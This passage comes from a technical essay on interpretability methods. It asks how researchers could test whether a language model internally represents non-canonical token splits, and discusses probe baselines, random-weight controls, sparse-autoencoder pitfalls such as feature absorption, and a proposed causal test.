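or 2.8 points. A gap of 5 points is less than twice that, so it could easily be chance.

The random labels have to follow the shortcut that researchers suspect. Busigin and Pinter shuffled the labels in their training data, and the probe's accuracy fell to chance, between 49 and 52 percent. But their test words were new to the probe, and shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new words. The result rules out a fault in the procedure, but the probe could still be recognising certain last pieces. To test for that, they could give the same random label to all splits that end in the same piece. A probe that did well on new words with these labels would be recognising the pieces.

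High selectivity doesn't rule out every shortcut. If odd splits have more tokens than ordinary ones, a probe that counts tokens will succeed on the real labels and fail on the random ones. Its selectivity will be high even though it has found nothing specific to odd splits.

### Controlling for surface differences

Braun tried to remove this kind of shortcut while studying a different problem, whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. The model's hidden states might separate questions it has seen from similar unseen ones, but a probe will use any difference between the two sets. Braun describes earlier work in which a classifier that didn't use the model at all could tell supposed training texts from others, because the texts came from different dates and so differed in topic and style.

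Braun's method therefore first requires that, if the model has not seen the benchmark, someone who reads only the text should do no better than chance at guessing which set an item came from. The method then measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, rather than how high it is, and subtracts a baseline obtained from placebo comparisons. The remainder should reflect the model's familiarity with the questions.

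The correction was necessary but unreliable. In six tests on real models, the baseline varied by as much as 29.1 percentage points between layers, and it varied more when the two sets differed more on the surface (correlation 0.87). But when Braun re-estimated the baseline using different random divisions of the data, the estimates varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the significance test allowed for. Accounting for this raised the p-value of the only result that had looked significant from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method found no clear evidence of familiarity, even in models deliberately trained on the test questions.

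Odd splits are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can present exactly the same text in two different splits, which removes any difference in topic, style, spelling or word frequency. Only the tokens differ, so a classifier that sees their number, lengths and frequencies, but not the hidden states, can serve as a baseline.

No baseline can remove the token differences entirely, though, because whether a split is canonical depends only on the tokens. The round-trip test (decoding the tokens to text and tokenizing it again) identifies every odd split without using the model, so no probe can be more accurate. A probe can only outperform simpler clues such as token count and frequency. That would show that the hidden states combine information about several tokens, but not that the model uses that information.

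### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights provides another baseline. It has learned nothing about language or its tokenizer, but each token still has its own embedding, and attention still mixes information from different positions. If a probe finds odd splits equally well in a random copy of a model, the probe's success isn't evidence that training gave the model a signal for them.

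Rubin and colleagues show that a random network can preserve some information about which sentence was altered. In OLMo 3 before any training, their probe found the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when they shuffled the labels. They then tested three random networks on lists of sentences, without instructions or a question. The probe was right 31.5 percent of the time immediately after the list and 21.5 percent of the time 256 tokens later, compared with about 11 percent when they had altered nothing.

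These accuracies don't carry over directly to odd splits. In the second experiment, the added vector was eight times as long as a typical hidden state, and the probe had to find where a change had occurred, not what kind of change it was. But the results show that a trace of an earlier change can spread to later tokens without any learning. This spread could also explain part of the distance that Wolf and colleagues measured between hidden states. They could check this by repeating the measurement on a random copy of the model.

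### Risks with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not necessarily avoid the problems of probes, even though it is trained without labels for odd splits. Researchers could run it on pairs of canonical and re-split texts, and they would almost certainly find features that are more active for the re-split versions. It would be hard to tell whether any of those features represents odd splits.

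Many sparse autoencoder features respond to particular tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that the usual autoencoders favour surface-level features because they are trained to reconstruct the hidden state at each token separately. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that autoencoder features are organised around the most common token sequences. In layer 8 of GPT-2, 76 percent of features responded to a single token. Common sequences also activated fewer features and were reconstructed more accurately. Re-split words will probably activate more features simply because they are uncommon sequences.

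The same problem affects more abstract features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features. Depending on the model, layer and data, between 30 and 78 percent of them drew more than half of their activity from 30 tokens. A candidate feature for odd splits would need the same check, especially because re-split text is full of short tokens that are rare elsewhere.

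*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) offers two measures for this, based on the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly:

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

purity = (places taken by the most frequent token) / 20

v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations, and different capitalizations count as the same token. Suppose a candidate's highest activations are 10 and 4, and "hou" or "Hou" takes 16 of the 20 places. The gap is 0.6 and the purity 0.8, so this is mostly a feature for "hou". The paper's strict thresholds picked out only 1.48 percent of the features in the smallest GPT-2. This is compatible with the 76 percent in *Tokenized SAEs*, because a feature can respond to a single token without depending mainly on it. A low score on these measures therefore doesn't rule out a feature that responds to a few dozen fragments.

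Features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from different random starting values. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that do not reappear include ones for punctuation, short word fragments and brittle strings of letters. Features that do not reappear are active at 0.18 percent of token positions on average, compared with 0.44 percent for those that do. A feature for odd splits might well resemble the unstable ones, since odd splits consist of fragments and are rare in ordinary text. Researchers would have to find it in several training runs before treating it as a property of the model.

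A general feature may also fail on particular tokens. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes features that seem to represent a word's first letter but stay inactive for some words that begin with that letter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists this problem, called *feature absorption*, among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

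Absorption can follow from the penalty on using many features. Suppose the hidden state for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with s" and one for everything else about the word. The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

| Active features | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with s" and "short" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One combined feature for "short" | √2 | 1.41λ |

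Using the combined feature lowers the training loss, so the feature for "starts with s" stays inactive on "short", even though the model's hidden state still contains that information.

The same could happen to a feature for odd splits. If ca | ts occurred often enough in the autoencoder's training data, a feature for that sequence might absorb the general signal, and the general feature would be inactive for ca | ts. Researchers looking for one feature that is active on every odd split would then miss a signal that the model has. A probe avoids this error because it reads the whole hidden state.

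Sparse autoencoders can also find plausible features in randomly initialized models, because even random embeddings give each token its own direction. A feature that responds to the token "hou" will be active on "hour" and "hound", and someone looking at those examples could easily think the model had learned it. Running the same search on a randomly initialized copy of the model shows how many candidates appear without training.

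### A test that could settle the question

A convincing test would remove the easy clues, show that the signal extends to new tokens, and change the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

The test should begin with pairs of splits that differ as little as possible. A good example is Geh and colleagues' invented word "Hypnopaturist", which has the canonical split Hyp | nop | atu | rist and the non-canonical split Hyp | no | patu | rist. Both have the same text, number of tokens, first token and last token, so a probe that reads the hidden state at "rist" can't use the word's meaning, its rarity, the sequence length or the token at that position to tell them apart. The toy tokenizer allows a similar pair, ho | th | ou | se and hot | h | ou | se.

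A probe could still identify odd splits from the middle tokens alone if some of those tokens appeared only in odd splits, so each token should appear equally often in canonical and non-canonical sequences. If "hot" appears in the odd split hot | h | ou | se, it should also appear in a canonical one, such as hot | s. Researchers can check the balance by training a linear classifier on the average of each word's input embeddings. With perfect balance, the classifier scores 50 percent, which is chance, so a probe of later layers that scores higher must be using information about how the tokens combine.

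The test words should also contain only tokens that the probe didn't see in training, since otherwise it could memorise pairs such as "hot" followed by "h". The two sets of splits should match in token frequency, token length, how often token boundaries fall between meaningful parts of the word, and the probability the model assigns to each token.

This requires many words in many sentences, because a handful of examples could be misleading. Wolf and colleagues tried to explain why some single splits affect a model's predictions more than others. The choice of sentence alone accounted for 16.7 percent of the variation in the size of the effect. Adding seven properties of the split, including the frequency of the pieces, the length of the original token and the position of the cut, raised this to only 23.2 percent, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

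A probe that passed these checks might still be detecting irregular text in general. Researchers could adapt Tsuji and colleagues' score for typo neurons to compare odd splits with other kinds of irregular text:

Δ = s(odd split) − max[s(usual split), s(misspelling), s(unexpected word)]

Here s is the average activity of the candidate direction. A high Δ means the direction is more active on odd splits than on misspelled words or correctly spelled words that are surprising in context. Researchers should also run the whole procedure on a control task and on a copy of the model with random weights.

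The causal part of the test needs a behaviour that should depend on the signal. One candidate is the misspelling that Zheng and colleagues' base models produced when answering requests in single-character tokens. If a signal for odd splits causes the misspelling, removing it while the model reads the request should improve the answer's spelling without changing its topic. Adding the signal while the model reads the same request in its usual tokens should cause misspellings.

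Removing a direction could also change the answer by damaging the model's ability to read, so researchers should check that the model still repeats re-split words as accurately as before. They should also check that removing random directions with the same effect on the size of the hidden states makes little difference. To test whether the signal is specific to splitting, they should remove it while the model reads a request with real misspellings in their usual tokens. If that improves the spelling just as much, the model probably has a general signal for irregular text rather than one specific to odd splits.

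The table shows which results would favour each side.

| Test | The model has its own signal | Only the probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens, matched pairs | Accuracy well above 50% | Accuracy near 50% |
| Random labels | Much lower accuracy than on real labels | Nearly the same accuracy |
| Copy with random weights | Much lower accuracy than in the trained model | About the same accuracy |
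| Misspellings and unexpected words | Weak response | Response as strong as for odd splits |
| Removing the direction | Better spelling, words still recognized | No change, or worse reading |
| Adding the direction to normal input | More misspelled words | No more than a random direction causes |

In an intermediate case, the probe would pass every check but removing the direction would change nothing. The model would then represent odd splits without using that direction for its answers. Dai and Fan found this pattern when they edited the counts their probes read at the end of a prompt. The model might also hold copies of the signal in other directions or at other tokens. To check, researchers could remove the direction, train a new probe and repeat until no probe succeeds.

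A failure to decode odd splits would be weaker evidence. As Braun notes in summarising earlier work on probes, it shows only that a linear classifier can't read the property at the point tested. The signal could be at an earlier token, in another layer, or in a form that only a non-linear classifier can read. Researchers can test their method's sensitivity by training a copy of the model to end its answer with a certain word whenever the request contains an odd split. That copy must have a usable signal, so if the method can't find it there, failing to find one in the original model is little evidence that none exists.

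Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the model can report the split. They could ask it which of two words has been split oddly, then remove the direction and ask again. If its accuracy fell to chance, the reports would depend on the signal. If the model couldn't answer in the first place, it might still have a signal, and might even be able to report it under other conditions. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, for example, the released model named the altered sentence 89.6 percent of the time when they changed the first layer, but only 37.7 percent when they made a change of the same relative size six layers later.

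Testing for awkward canonical splits requires a different design, because a tokenizer gives each text only one canonical split. Researchers could use models that differ only in their tokenizers, such as the TokSuite models. If one tokenizer produces tug | boat and another produces tu | gbo | at, each split is canonical for its own model. A probe for awkward splits, trained separately on each model using other words, should respond to "tugboat" only in the model that receives tu | gbo | at. If it responds in both, it has probably learned something about the word rather than the split.
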